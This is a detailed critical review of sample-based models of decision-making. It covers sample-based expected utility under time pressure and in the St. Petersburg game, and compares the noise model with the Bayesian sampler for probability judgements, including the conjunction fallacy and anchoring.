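The best evidence for SbEU comes from a prediction that the modellers tested on new data. With one sample, the model predicts a framing effect, in which people avoid risk with gains and seek it with losses at all probabilities. With two samples, it predicts the fourfold pattern. So if less time means fewer samples, a tight deadline should turn the fourfold pattern into a framing effect.

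da Silva Castanheira, Nobandegani and Otto (2019), in *Sample-based Variant of Expected Utility Explains Effects of Time Pressure*, recruited 100 people online. Each made 120 choices between a sure amount and a gamble, half of them about gains and half about losses. The gamble's outcome had a probability of either 10% or less or 90% or more. Participants had 1.5 seconds to think in one block and 5 seconds in the other, followed in both by one second to respond. The researchers excluded 28 people, most of them for choosing badly on trials where one option was clearly better.

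The results went in the predicted direction. With 5 seconds, the gap between losses and gains depended on probability (regression coefficient −0.37, standard error 0.18, *p* = 0.04). With 1.5 seconds, people paid less attention to probability (0.28, standard error 0.08, *p* = 0.001). They still chose the better option on 91% of the trials with a clear answer, so they were not just guessing.

The researchers also measured how quickly each person could check pairs of digits and symbols against a key, reasoning that faster people would draw more samples in the same time. Faster people came closer to the fourfold pattern, both with 5 seconds (−0.51, standard error 0.24, *p* = 0.03) and with 1.5 seconds (−0.30, standard error 0.12, *p* = 0.01). It helps that two ways of varying the number of samples gave similar results, although several of these effects are only just significant.

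However, the 5-second choices fell short of a true fourfold pattern, which would require people to gamble more on unlikely gains than on unlikely losses. The overall tendency to gamble more on losses had a coefficient of 1.44, about four times the size of its interaction with probability. Taken at face value, these figures mean that people gambled more on losses at both high and low probabilities, with probability changing only the size of the gap. With two samples, SbEU predicts a clear reversal at low probabilities, with people gambling 63% of the time on an unlikely gain of $100 and 29% of the time on an unlikely loss.

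A simpler explanation is that people who have 1.5 seconds to look at two bar charts may not take in the probabilities at all. *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked people's eyes during similar choices and found that hurried participants looked at fewer things, for less time, and showed a stronger framing effect. SbEU assumes that people know every payoff and probability before they start to sample, so it does not allow for errors that come from missing some of them.

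Experiments by other groups have produced conflicting results on the effect of time pressure. *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options* reports more caution with gains and more gambling with losses, but also notes that there is no consensus. In *The effect of fast and slow decisions on risk taking*, hurried people were more cautious with gains in three of four experiments, but the difference was significant in only one. *High But Not Low Probability of Gain Elicits a Positive Feeling* found no detectable effect of a 4-second limit on framing in a check with 40 people, though a sample of that size could easily miss one.

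In *The Effect of Time Pressure on Risky Financial Decisions from Description*, Wegier and Spaniol (2015) gave 40 students a personal deadline based on how fast each had answered in practice. Under pressure, the students gambled on 32% of choices about losses, down from 38%, and on 40% of choices about gains, up from 34%, though the increase for gains was not quite significant. Both changes are the opposite of what a stronger framing effect would produce. With a single sample, SbEU predicts more gambling on losses than on gains.

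One detail of their data does fit the model. Under time pressure, the students gambled less when the better outcome was unlikely and, on the whole, more when it was likely. SbEU's predictions change in the same way when the number of samples falls from two to one. But the unhurried students showed no sign of the fourfold pattern that this change is supposed to start from. They took 4.6 seconds to respond on average, close to the 5 seconds that da Silva Castanheira and colleagues allowed.

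None of these experiments was designed to test SbEU. *Cognitive Models as Simulators* (2022) lists many findings that the model explains, but Nobandegani co-wrote the studies behind them, and no independent group appears to have tested the model directly. The closest to such a test is Spicer and colleagues' experiment with typed outcomes. Its result is also some evidence against SbEU, since the model favours extreme outcomes much as utility-weighted sampling does.

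A stricter test would give people much more time. The 2018 paper predicts that choices after long deliberation will resemble choices from a single sample, because with many samples ties become rare and the curvature of utility determines the choice. The fourfold pattern should therefore fade when people think for longer. The classic demonstrations of the pattern had no tight deadline, which already counts against this prediction unless people stop at two samples no matter how much time they have.

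## The game valued from a single sample

In 2019 Nobandegani and colleagues applied SbEU to the St. Petersburg game to explain four of Hayden and Platt's findings: a cap on the prizes barely changes bids, more plays raise them, most bids are below twice the seed, and bids rise linearly with the seed. They simulated 1,000 bidders who each imagined one outcome, and concluded that all four findings reflect the best use of limited mental resources. They repeated the claim in a journal article in 2020.

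They accept that the median heuristic fits the same findings, but object that it is a rule for one puzzle, whereas SbEU already covers many other risky choices. That would be an advantage, but the model is simple enough to work through by hand, and the published version reproduces only two of the four findings. Its utility function accounts for most of its success with those two.

### How a simulated bidder values the game

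A prize of *x* dollars has a utility of *x* to the power 0.35, so $1 is worth 1 unit, $2 is worth 1.27 and $1,000 is worth only 11. Nobandegani and colleagues describe this as a standard curve from prospect theory, but it bends far more sharply than the curve Tversky and Kahneman estimated, which had an exponent of 0.88.

The modellers again set the average utility to zero in the formula for the odds. With one sample, the formula then reduces to

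*q*(*o*) ∝ *p*(*o*) × √(*u*(*o*)² + *u*(*o*))

For the $1 prize this gives ½ × √(1 + 1) = 0.707, for the $2 prize 0.426, and for the $4 prize 0.258. All the rows add up to 1.805, so the chance of imagining the $1 prize is 0.707/1.805, or 39%.

| Prize | Utility | True probability | Chance of imagining it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1.00 | 50% | 39% |
| $2 | 1.27 | 25% | 24% |
| $4 | 1.62 | 12.5% | 14% |
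| $8 | 2.07 | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| $16 | 2.64 | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| $32 or more | 3.36 or more | 3.1% | 8.8% |

With one sample, the bidder's estimate is the utility of the imagined prize. Over many bidders, the estimates average 1.81, compared with the game's true expected utility of 1.38.

Setting the average utility to zero, rather than its true value of 1.38, improves the model's fit to Hayden and Platt's survey, in which 20% of people bid exactly $2. With the true value, bidders would be less likely to imagine prizes near $2, because the utility of those prizes is close to the average. Only 11% of bidders would imagine winning $2, and 31% would imagine $8 or more. However, the shortcut is harder to justify here than in a choice between two options, where the typical difference in utility might well be near zero. Every prize in this game is positive, so the average utility can't be zero.

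Each simulated bidder draws the outcome with a Metropolis–Hastings walk over the possible tosses. Under the new odds, the walk accepts a proposed step from toss 1 to toss 2 about 60% of the time, compared with 50% under the coin's own probabilities. The conference paper doesn't report where the walk starts or how many steps it takes, and both affect the bids. If the walk starts at toss 1 and is equally likely to propose a step up or down, it has a 64% chance of being at toss 1 after two steps, well above the 39% in the table. A short walk would therefore lower the bids by itself, while a long one takes much more effort than "one sample" suggests.

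### Why imagining large prizes too often barely raises the bids

Nobandegani and colleagues object that the median heuristic and Bernoulli's calculation both fail to account for people's tendency to overestimate extreme events. They consider it a key contribution that their simulated bidders over-represent the large prizes and still bid little.

Bidders imagine the $1,024 prize 6.5 times as often as its probability warrants, and the $1,048,576 prize about 71 times as often. But the true chance of the second prize is about one in two million, so only one bidder in 29,000 imagines it. With each additional toss, the probability halves and the other factor in the formula grows by at most 27%, so the chance of imagining the prize falls by at least 36%. More than three-quarters of the bidders imagine winning $4 or less.

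So the argument is correct, but only because the utility function is so sharply curved. With one sample and the exponent of 0.85 from *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, the median imagined prize would be $32. The sharper curve would also help a rival theory, cumulative prospect theory. With the exponent of 0.35 and Tversky and Kahneman's probability weights, that theory values the game at about $6.20, even though those weights also exaggerate small chances. The objection that prospect theory gives the game an infinite value depends on the usual, less curved utility function.

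The exaggeration in SbEU also disappears as people take more samples, because the importance weights correct for it. A bidder with unlimited time would reach the true expected utility and value the game as an unbiased bidder with the same utility curve would.

### Turning utility into dollars

A bid is an amount of money, while the model's estimate is in units of utility, and the conference paper doesn't explain how it gets from one to the other. There are at least three possibilities:

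- Reading utility directly as dollars gives an average bid of $1.81.
- Averaging the utilities over all bidders and then converting the average gives $5.42.
- Converting each bidder's estimate separately gives a median bid of $2 and an infinite average.

Only the last makes sense for a model of individual people. Someone who imagines winning $8 has an estimate of 2.07 units, which converts back to $8, so each person bids the prize they imagined. The average bid is infinite because the chance of imagining a prize falls by less than half per row while the prize doubles. A simulation of 1,000 people would still produce a finite average, but 59% of the time at least one person would imagine a prize of $32,768 or more, and that bid alone would add at least $32 to the average.

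The published graphs seem to plot utility as dollars. The vertical axis of the graph of average bids for seeds from $1 to $10 runs from $1.50 to $4.50. The average utility estimates, read as dollars, fit that range, at 1.81 for the $1 seed and 4.17 for the $10 seed. If the modellers had converted each bid from utility to dollars, even the median for the $10 seed would have been $20.

Reading utility as dollars produces strange individual bids. The possible bids are $1, $1.27, $1.62, $2.07 and so on, and 24% of people would be expected to bid $1.27. Nobody would be expected to bid $2, which was the second most common bid in the survey, or the average of $1.81. The published 2018 version of *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making* makes a similar point about utility-weighted sampling, noting in a footnote that the average of that model's estimates assumes many runs of mental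 simulation.

### The four findings

The table compares both readings of SbEU with the median heuristic and with exact expected utility, which uses the same exponent of 0.35 but no sampling. Under exact expected utility, the certainty equivalent of the standard game is 1.38 to the power 1/0.35, or $2.50.

| Version | People's bids | SbEU, utility read as dollars (average) | SbEU, converted to dollars (median) | Exact expected utility | Median heuristic |
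|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard game | $1.50 | $1.81 | $2 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| Top prize $8 | $1.50 or $2 | $1.36 | $2 | $2.03 | $1.50 |
| Top prize $32,768 | $1.50 or $2 | $1.77 | $2 | $2.50 | $1.50 |
| 1-cent seed | About 1.5 cents | 33 cents | 2 cents | 2.5 cents | 1.5 cents |
| $4 seed | About $6 | $2.99 | $8 | $10 | $6 |
| Two plays, per game | Not asked, but bids rose from 1 play to 10 | $1.81 | $2.50 | $2.96 | $1.75 |

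Every model predicts that capping the prizes has little effect. Exact expected utility rises by 23% from the shortest version to the full game, and SbEU's average rises by 33%. These changes would be hard to detect in a survey where most people answer in whole dollars. They are in the same direction as the rise Neugebauer found at low caps.

The prediction for the $8 version also depends on how the question was worded. In Hayden and Platt's paper, three tails in a row guarantee $8. But according to the *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox"*, people were told they would receive $8 for heads on the fourth toss, and were not told what would happen after a fourth tail. If a fourth tail pays nothing, the game's exact value under the same curve is $1.49.

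SbEU reproduces the finding that people bid less than twice the seed when its utilities are read directly as dollars, since 77% of its bids are then below $2. When the utilities are converted to their dollar equivalents, the median bid is exactly twice the seed and 37% of bids are higher. Exact expected utility does worst, valuing the game at $2.50. A smaller exponent would help only a little, because the value falls towards Bernoulli's $2 as the exponent approaches zero and never goes below it.

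The bid comes down, however, if the buyer treats the price as part of the gamble. Nobandegani and colleagues do specify a utility for losses, under which losing *x* dollars is worth minus *x* to the power 0.45. But they value the ticket by its prizes alone, so the loss curve plays no part. Someone who pays $2 loses $1 half the time, breaks even a quarter of the time and otherwise comes out ahead. The expected utility of that purchase is

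−½ × 1 + ⅛ × 2^0.35 + 1/16 × 6^0.35 + 1/32 × 14^0.35 + … = −0.002

This is so close to zero that the highest acceptable price is $2.00 to the nearest cent. With a top prize of $8, that price is $1.94. The paper's utility function, applied without sampling, therefore predicts low bids that caps on the prize barely change.

This result requires the sharp curve. Hayden and Platt cite a calculation by the economist Colin Camerer that relies instead on loss aversion and a limited bank. In his calculation, someone who gives losses twice the weight of gains would pay up to $17.55 for a game with a $2 seed and a top prize of $1 billion.

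When the seed changed, people's bids stayed close to one and a half times its value. In the published simulation, making the seed ten times as large multiplies the average bid by only 2.3. The modellers report a correlation of 0.976 between seed and bid and take this as evidence that the simulation accounts for the finding accurately. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a straight line, and that line may be much too flat and start far above zero. For example, over the same ten seeds, the curve *x* to the power 0.35 has a correlation of 0.981 with *x*.

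The failure is clearest for the 1-cent game, which the modellers didn't simulate. If we read the model's bids as dollars, the average is 33 cents, or 33 times the seed.

Converting the estimates to dollars fixes this completely. The median bid is then always the second-smallest prize, which is twice the seed. Exact expected utility also makes bids proportional to the seed, because multiplying every prize by a number multiplies the certainty equivalent by the same number. As with Bernoulli's logarithm, bids under this curve are no longer proportional once the player's other wealth is counted, so the prediction holds only for people who think about the prizes separately from their savings.

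Bids for other gambles may not typically be proportional to the stakes. Khaw, Li and Woodford (2022), in *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, asked people what they would pay for lotteries and found that the discount or premium for risk varied systematically with the stakes. A given percentage increase in the payoff raised bids by a constant percentage, but one that differed from the increase in the payoff. If that pattern applied to the St. Petersburg game, bids would not be strictly proportional to the stakes, but the pattern would hardly justify paying 33 cents for the 1-cent version.

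The published simulation of repeated games covers 1 to 10 plays, and its average bids correlate with the number of plays at 0.9998. The graph almost certainly shows the total bid, because its axis ends at $18 and ten games valued separately at $1.81 each come to $18.10. A total that rises in a straight line means a constant bid per game, whereas Hayden and Platt reported that bids per game rose. Nobandegani and colleagues present the result as a qualitative match, but any model in which people pay something for each extra game would match in that sense.

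The modellers can't have treated the ten games as one large gamble, because the curve would then have stayed far below 18. The median total of ten plays is about $29, which has a utility of only 3.2.

If a person imagines each game in a batch once and adds up the prizes, the median bid rises from $2 for a single game to $2.50 per game for a batch of two. The bid per game keeps rising with larger batches because someone who imagines more games is more likely to think of a large prize. But a person would have to imagine 1,000 games to value the largest batch, so it is hard to call the method a shortcut in that case.

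### Why a utility curve predicts higher bids for repeated games

Exact expected utility also predicts the rise. Bernoulli's logarithm is a counterexample to Hayden and Platt's claim that utility curves predict the opposite. A short proof shows that the claim also fails for every concave power curve applied to the winnings alone.

Let *X* and *Y* be the payoffs of two plays. For a power function, doubling the winnings multiplies all utilities by the same factor. The value of each game in the pair is therefore the certainty equivalent of the average payoff, (*X* + *Y*)/2. Because the curve is concave, the utility of an average is at least the average of the utilities:

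*u*((*X* + *Y*)/2) ≥ ½*u*(*X*) + ½*u*(*Y*)

The expected value of the right-hand side is the expected utility of a single play. The average of two plays therefore has a higher expected utility than one play, and so a higher certainty equivalent. At an exponent of 0.35, the certainty equivalent is $2.96 for the average of two plays and $2.50 for one play.

The same argument works for larger batches. Leaving out each of *n* + 1 plays in turn gives *n* + 1 averages of *n* plays. The average of all *n* + 1 plays is the average of these averages, so its expected utility is at least as high as theirs. The value per game therefore rises with every extra play.

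This means that the rise in bids can't distinguish the median heuristic from an ordinary utility curve.

It is even possible to match all four findings with a utility curve alone. Let the utility of a prize of *x* dollars be −1/*x*. The expected utility of the game is then

−(½ × 1 + ¼ × ½ + ⅛ × ¼ + …) = −2/3

and the certainty equivalent is exactly $1.50. It is $1.49 when the top prize is $8, it is proportional to the seed, and it rises to $1.80 per game for two plays. This would be a terrible theory of choice in general, because someone with this curve would pay nothing for any gamble with a chance, however small, of winning nothing. But it fits the four findings at least as well as SbEU does, so the findings don't establish that people sample.

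### Games with faster-growing prizes

SbEU's odds exist only if the terms of the formula add up to a finite total, which requires a finite expected utility. Menger's trick therefore works against SbEU as well as Bernoulli's theory. If the prize on toss *n* has a utility of 2ⁿ, every row has almost the same weight, but infinitely many rows can't all have almost the same chance of coming to mind.

A simulated bidder could still run the random walk and bid the prize where it stopped, but the bid would depend on the length of the walk. With the exponent of 0.35, the first three prizes are about $7, $52 and $380. After a hundred proposed steps from the first toss, the walk would typically be around the sixth or seventh row, where the prizes are about $145,000 and $1 million, and more steps would take it further. The model could then explain low bids only if people stop early, and the modellers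 give no rule for stopping.

Even when the odds exist, other quantities may be infinite. For the standard game, these are the limits on the exponent:

| The exponent must be below | For this to be finite |
|---|---|
| 1 | The expected utility, and the total needed to define SbEU's odds |
| 1/2 | The average SbEU estimate from one sample |
| 1/2 | The mean-squared error of one sample drawn at the true probabilities |
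| 1/3 | The mean-squared error of one SbEU sample |

The 2018 paper's exponent of 0.85 would give an infinite average estimate, even if utility is treated as dollars. The modellers describe the St. Petersburg results as coming from "a single parameterization". That is true of the four simulations but not of their work as a whole, because they needed a much lower exponent for this game than for the fourfold pattern.

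Hayden and Platt's survey contained a version that would test the models much better than the standard game. The prize started at $1 and quadrupled with each toss. The median payoff is between $1 and $4, or $2.50 by the usual convention, and Treisman's rule gives $4. Exact expected utility with the exponent of 0.35 gives $16.42. In SbEU, the median imagined prize is $16, while the average estimate in utility units is infinite. These predictions are far enough apart that even a small survey could separate them, but Hayden and Platt don't report the answers. They say only that people would intuitively pay no more than a modest sum for games like this. If that means a few dollars, it favours the simple heuristics over both SbEU and the utility curve.

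### Whether one sample is a rational choice here

By the modellers' own standard of mean-squared error, one SbEU sample is never more accurate than one drawn at the true probabilities. In the standard game, the error is infinite for SbEU and 0.76 for sampling at the true probabilities.

The infinite figure comes from prizes too rare to matter in practice, and an exponent just below a third would make it finite. Capping the game hardly improves the comparison for SbEU. In the version that ends after 15 tails, its error is 3.96, compared with 0.69 for ordinary sampling.

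The infinite error also makes the simulated averages unreliable, even with 1,000 bidders, and the standard error that the modellers plot for the uncapped game estimates a quantity that has no finite value. Their rank correlations for the seed experiment imply that one seed produced a lower average bid than the next smaller seed, which the formula never predicts.

With many samples and the proper weights, SbEU's squared error is about a third of ordinary sampling's (0.25 compared with 0.76, each divided by the number of samples). But the account of the paradox works only if people imagine a single outcome.

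For such people, always imagining the $2 prize would reduce the squared error to 0.01. Treisman's expectation heuristic produces the same bid, so this simple rule about the average length of the game is more accurate than either kind of sampling.

### What sampling adds to a utility curve

If the utility curve explains most of the pattern in typical bids, the best reason to add sampling is that people's bids differ. Under exact expected utility, people with the same curve make the same bid. Different curves would produce different bids, but it is hard to find a curve that makes someone bid $1. The game always pays at least $1 and pays more half the time, so a person who values it at $1 must place no value on the chance of winning more. Yet $1 was the most common bid. In a sampling model, anyone who imagines heads on the first toss bids $1.

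The shares of people who made each bid allow a rough test, provided that each bidder's estimate is converted to dollars.

| | $1 | $2 | More than $2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample at the true probabilities | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| One SbEU sample | 39% | 24% | 37% |
| All 220 bidders | 31% | 20% | 25% |
| The 167 bidders in these three groups | 41% | 26% | 34% |

SbEU fits the last row well, and better than ordinary sampling does. This is probably the best evidence for the model in Hayden and Platt's data, and the modellers didn't use it. But the comparison leaves out 53 people who bid less than $1 or between $1 and $2, bids that neither kind of single sample can produce. If the 26 people who offered something less than $1 had imagined a $1 prize and wanted a profit, the shares would be 49%, 22% and 29%, which are closer to the true probabilities. People also like round numbers, so peaks at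 $1 and $2 could appear without any sampling.

Asking the same person to value the game twice would be a stronger test. Someone with a fixed utility curve should give the same answer both times, apart from small errors. Under SbEU, bids based on two independent samples would match only 24% of the time, and otherwise one would be at least double the other.

Hayden and Platt may already have the data for this. According to the *Supplement to "The mean, the median, and the St. Petersburg Paradox"*, the twenty people who bid real money then filled in a printed survey whose first question was about the same game. The survey also included the almost identical version with a 99-cent seed. The paper compares groups and doesn't report how consistent each person was. Many people would presumably remember their first answer and repeat it, so consistent bids wouldn't refute sampling. But frequent jumps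 from $1 to $4 and back would be hard to explain with a utility curve.

Unlike a utility curve alone, sampling also predicts how time affects bids. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues tested the effects of deadlines and mental speed in simpler gambles, but nobody appears to have done the same for the St. Petersburg game. SbEU predicts that bids will converge near $2.50 as people take more samples. Hurried bidders should disagree more and choose $1 more often. If extra time left the spread of bids unchanged, differences between people would explain that spread better than differences in the outcomes they happened to imagine.

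## Judging probabilities from samples drawn in the mind

A utility curve can explain most bids on the St. Petersburg game without any sampling. Questions about probability are a cleaner test of sampling because answering them doesn't require a utility curve. To judge how likely rain is, someone could recall ten days and report the share that were wet. That share would be right on average. But people's probability judgements are wrong in consistent ways, and a sampling theory has to explain why. In one model, the errors come from misread memories. In a rival model, they come from a sensible correction for having few samples.

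### Two ways to pull a judgement towards one half

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, suppose that memory holds a record of past episodes, each with a mark for whether some event happened. A person reads the marks and reports the share that say yes, but misreads each mark with probability *d*. If the true share is *p*, correct readings contribute *p*(1 − *d*) to the yeses and misreadings contribute (1 − *p*)*d*, so the average judgement is

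(1 − 2*d*)*p* + *d*

In Costello and Watts's "probability theory plus noise" model, with *d* = 0.1, an event with a probability of 5% gets an average judgement of 14%, one with a probability of 95% gets 86%, and one with a probability of 50% still gets 50%. Psychologists call this avoidance of extremes "conservatism", and it is one of the best-established findings about probability judgements.

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, assume instead that people read their samples correctly but don't take a small sample at face value. Someone who imagines one throw at a coconut shy, and sees the coconut fall, shouldn't conclude that every throw will succeed. In their model, the person adds β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the *N* real samples before working out the share. With one success and β = 1, the answer is 2/3 instead of 1. The imaginary results represent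 a prior, a belief held in advance about which probabilities are common. Setting β to 1 treats all probabilities as equally common, and smaller values favour those near 0 and 1. The average judgement is

(*Np* + β)/(*N* + 2β)

This equals the noise model's average whenever *d* = β/(*N* + 2β). With eight samples and β = 1, *d* is 1/10, and the average judgement of a 5% event is (0.4 + 1)/10, or 14% again.

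The two accounts can still predict different individual answers. With two samples and β = 1, the Bayesian sampler allows only 25%, 50% and 75%. Someone who reads two memories, sometimes misreading them, will answer 0%, 50% or 100%. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sundh and colleagues, 2023) cites four experiments in which answers varied less than the raw shares of samples would, as the prior predicts.

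The correction helps when all probabilities are equally common. With two samples, it reduces the typical error from 29 percentage points to 20. But it works badly for rare events. Someone who imagined two lottery draws and lost both would put the chance of winning at 25%. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater accept that a single all-purpose prior isn't the best one when people know what they are judging. They also point out that using it for "icy", "icy and frosty" and "icy and not frosty" is inconsistent, because the three priors can't all be right. The model is therefore rational only in a loose sense, but with a consistent prior its average judgements would obey probability theory and it would no longer explain the biases.

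### The conjunction fallacy and separately judged parts

In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. According to *Irrationality in humans and creativity in AI*, 85% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer statement can't be more probable. Ranking it higher is called the conjunction fallacy.

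Random errors can produce the fallacy if a person reads memory afresh for each statement. Suppose someone reads 100 memories and misreads a quarter of them, the rate that Costello and Watts use in their simulations. The person will still rate the conjunction higher than the single event 18% of the time if it is 10 percentage points less probable, and 47% of the time if the two are equally probable. The fallacy should therefore be most common when the two probabilities are close, and Costello and Watts cite several studies that found this. *Evaluating the role of mental sampling in probability judgments* (Liu, Bröder and Singmann, 2025) also reports that illogical rankings of probabilities occur predictably.

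The simple noise model can't produce a conjunction fallacy rate above 50%, but the rate for the Linda question is 85%. Costello and Watts reply that features of the question inflate the rate, and that it falls to 50% or less in better-controlled experiments. But their own data are also hard to reconcile with this limit. When 83 people judged the chances of Irish weather such as "cloudy and frosty", 49% of their answers about conjunctions were fallacies. That is an average over twelve pairs of events, and the model predicts a rate near 50% only for pairs where the conjunction is almost as likely as one of the events alone.

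Costello and Watts later assumed that people misread combinations more often than single events. The equivalent assumption in the Bayesian sampler is that people draw fewer samples for combinations, because each sample takes longer to check. Suppose a person with β = 1 draws eight samples for a single event and three for a conjunction. If the true probabilities are 5% for the single event and 4% for the conjunction, the person's average judgements are 14% and 22% respectively.

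Either model needs the extra assumption of unequal noise to explain the results of *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a survey of over 2,000 people. One group rated how probable "bank teller" was on a six-point scale, and another rated "feminist bank teller". The averages were 2.43 and 3.38, and a second wave gave similar results. If the noise were equal, the average for a conjunction could never exceed the average for one of its parts.

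But a pull towards one half can't move a judgement past one half. In a version of Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with a scale from 1 to 9, people gave "bank teller" an average of 3.5 and the conjunction 5.6. If the midpoint of 5 means even odds, neither model can produce both figures. The conjunction would have to be more likely than not, and "bank teller", which is at least as likely, would then be rated above 5 too.

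The models do better with a bias that psychologists call subadditivity. When people separately judge the chances of dying from a heart attack, from cancer and from other natural causes, the answers usually add up to more than their judgement for natural causes as a whole. In the noise model, each judgement brings its own *d*, so the excess for *n* parts is

(*n* − 1)*d*

Suppose an event with a probability of 60% has three parts of 20% each. With *d* = 0.1, the average judgement is 58% for the whole and 26% for each part. The judgements of the parts add up to 78%, which is 20 points more than the judgement of the whole.

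The same formulas imply that judgements of an event and its opposite add up to 100% on average, and experiments have generally found this. An older theory, which attributed subadditivity to the attention that naming a part draws to it, needed a separate rule to explain why the two judgements add up to 100%. *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* notes that there are some reported exceptions, but that nobody has yet established how robust they are. If they hold up, both models will need changing.

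### Combinations in which the biases should cancel

Costello and Watts's most original idea was to look for sums in which the noise disappears. For any events A and B, probability theory requires that

*X* = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

In the noise model, each of the four judgements contains one *d*. *X* adds two of the judgements and subtracts the other two, so the *d*s cancel and *X* should average zero even though each judgement is biased. In the Irish weather data, *X* averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale.

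A second experiment with 66 students was less tidy. *X* averaged −3.90, and another combination,

*Y* = P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(B) − P(A and not B)

averaged 3.82. Both are more than three standard errors from zero if we treat all 594 values as independent. Costello and Watts pool the two and report an average of −0.01, but this only shows that two errors in opposite directions cancel. Extra noise for combinations could explain such errors.

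They also tested sums in which some noise should be left over.

| Sum of judgements | Noise left over | Average |
|---|---|---|
| P(A and not B) + P(A and B) − P(A) | *d* | 26.50 |
| P(B and not A) + P(A and B) − P(B) | *d* | 26.23 |
| The two rows above added together | 2*d* | 52.72 |

The last row of the table is the sum of the other two whatever people answer, so the doubling there isn't a test, although Costello and Watts count it as a confirmed prediction. Their other example of doubling is also the sum of two simpler combinations. Subtracting the first row from the second always gives *Y*, which should therefore be −0.27. The paper reports 3.82, so at least one of its figures must be wrong.

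The size of the leftover noise is a problem for the Bayesian sampler. A *d* of about 0.25 implies two samples if β is 1. But Zhu, Sanborn and Chater also estimated β from how often English speakers use phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely", and got 0.27, which would mean that people draw about half a sample.

A weighted average is a simple counterexample to Costello and Watts's argument that no heuristic could make *X* cancel unless it implicitly followed probability theory. Suppose people judge "A and B" by averaging the two probabilities, with 70% of the weight on the lower one, and judge "A or B" with 70% of the weight on the higher one. For events of 20% and 60%, their answers are 32% and 48%. These add up to 80%, as do the original probabilities, so *X* is exactly zero. But judging "A and B" to be 32% likely is a fallacy, because it can't be more likely than the 20% event.

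Nilsson, Juslin and colleagues proposed an averaging model of this type. Averaging has other problems. It produces the conjunction fallacy for almost every pair of events unless random noise removes it, yet people rarely commit the fallacy for some pairs. The model also predicts that people with noisier judgements commit fewer fallacies, but Costello and Watts found that they commit more (a correlation of 0.57). However, some correlation was bound to appear, because Costello and Watts's measure of a person's noise rises when the person gives higher answers for conjunctions, and higher answers also produce fallacies.

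### Where the models disagree

The two models make different predictions about conditional probabilities, such as the chance of frost on an icy day. In the noise model, a person divides the number of days that seem both icy and frosty by the number that seem icy. Misreadings affect both counts. In the Bayesian sampler, the person thinks only of icy days and judges the chance of frost in the usual way.

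Suppose 10% of days are icy, 10% are frosty and 80% of icy days are frosty. With *d* = 0.1, the average judged probability of frost on an icy day is about 43% under the noise model and 74% under the Bayesian sampler.

The models also disagree about this sum:

P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) − P(A)

It should be zero according to probability theory, and the noise model also predicts zero for people's judgements. *A model of conditional probability judgment* reports an experiment whose results agreed closely with such predictions. The Bayesian sampler predicts about 5 points for the icy and frosty days above, and a negative result when the two events are closely linked and common.

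Zhu, Sanborn and Chater asked 59 students about two pairs of closely linked descriptions of English weather, "icy" and "frosty" for rare weather, and "normal" and "typical" for common weather. They checked four sums of this type for each pair. All four were above zero for the rare pair, and three of the four were significantly below zero for the common pair, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler's average predictions also fitted best for 40 of the 59 students, while the noise model's fitted best for 18.

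In another experiment, 84 students judged weakly linked pairs such as "cold" and "rainy". The sums were mostly close to zero, which doesn't distinguish the models. The students also judged "warm" and "snowy", a strongly linked pair that would have been a useful further test, but the paper leaves it out of the analysis.

The evidence for the Bayesian sampler is weaker for individual answers than for averages. The Bayesian sampler fitted individual answers better if people were assumed to draw at most 17 samples. If that limit was raised to 24 or more, the noise model fitted most people better in the second experiment. The noise model could also adopt the Bayesian sampler's treatment of conditional probabilities, and the two models would then predict the same averages. The results therefore favour the idea that people think only of icy days over the idea that they divide two counts, but they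 don't settle whether people misread memories or correct for small samples.

### Samples that depend on one another

Both models treat samples as independent, but each thought tends to depend on the one before it. People who name animals as they come to mind, for example, often move from one animal to a similar one. In *Where do hypotheses come from?*, Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman therefore proposed that people sample by MCMC, moving by small steps from one possibility to the next. Under this proposal, the wording of a question can affect the answer by setting the starting point.

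For example, people give a higher probability to "baby bottles and other bottles made of glass" than to "bottles made of glass", although the two descriptions mean the same thing. Starting with an unusual example, such as a shampoo bottle, lowers the probability they give. A fixed bias towards one half can't explain these effects. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both effects in one experimental set-up, but only partly confirmed their predictions about time pressure and mental load.

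*The anchoring bias reflects rational use of cognitive resources* (2017) helped to establish a similar explanation for anchoring. Tversky and Kahneman asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that are African was above or below a random number, then asked them to estimate it. Their estimates were biased towards the random number. If people start their walk at that number and stop early, they won't have moved far enough away from it. Suppose a person's beliefs centre on 30%, the random number is 65%, and each step on average closes a fifth of the remaining gap. The estimate will average about 41% after five steps and just over 30% after twenty.

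Zhu, Sundh and colleagues extended this idea to choices, response times and confidence. Suppose someone sees a cloud of dots and has to say whether there are more than 25. In their model, the person imagines one possible number after another until the samples supporting one answer outnumber those supporting the other by a set margin. Responses take longer when more samples are needed. Confidence is the share of samples that support the chosen answer, corrected by a prior as in the Bayesian sampler. The following example uses β = 1 and a margin of two.

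| Samples drawn | For and against | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2–0 | 75% |
| 4 | 3–1 | 67% |
| 10 | 6–4 | 58% |
| 100 | 51–49 | 51% |

Slow decisions are therefore less confident, as experiments have found. But asking people to be careful makes them both slower and more confident. Waiting for a wider margin before deciding explains this, since a 4–0 lead, for example, gives 83% confidence.

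The dependence between samples helps explain why mistakes often take longer than correct answers when people try to be accurate. If samples were independent and the margins equal, right and wrong answers would take the same time on average. In the researchers' simulations, wrong answers were slower than right ones when successive samples resembled one another.

The model also covers an effect opposite to anchoring, in which later estimates move away from a comparison number that is close to the truth. A person stops sampling only when clearly more samples fall on one side of that number than the other, so the samples available for the estimate tend to lie on that side.

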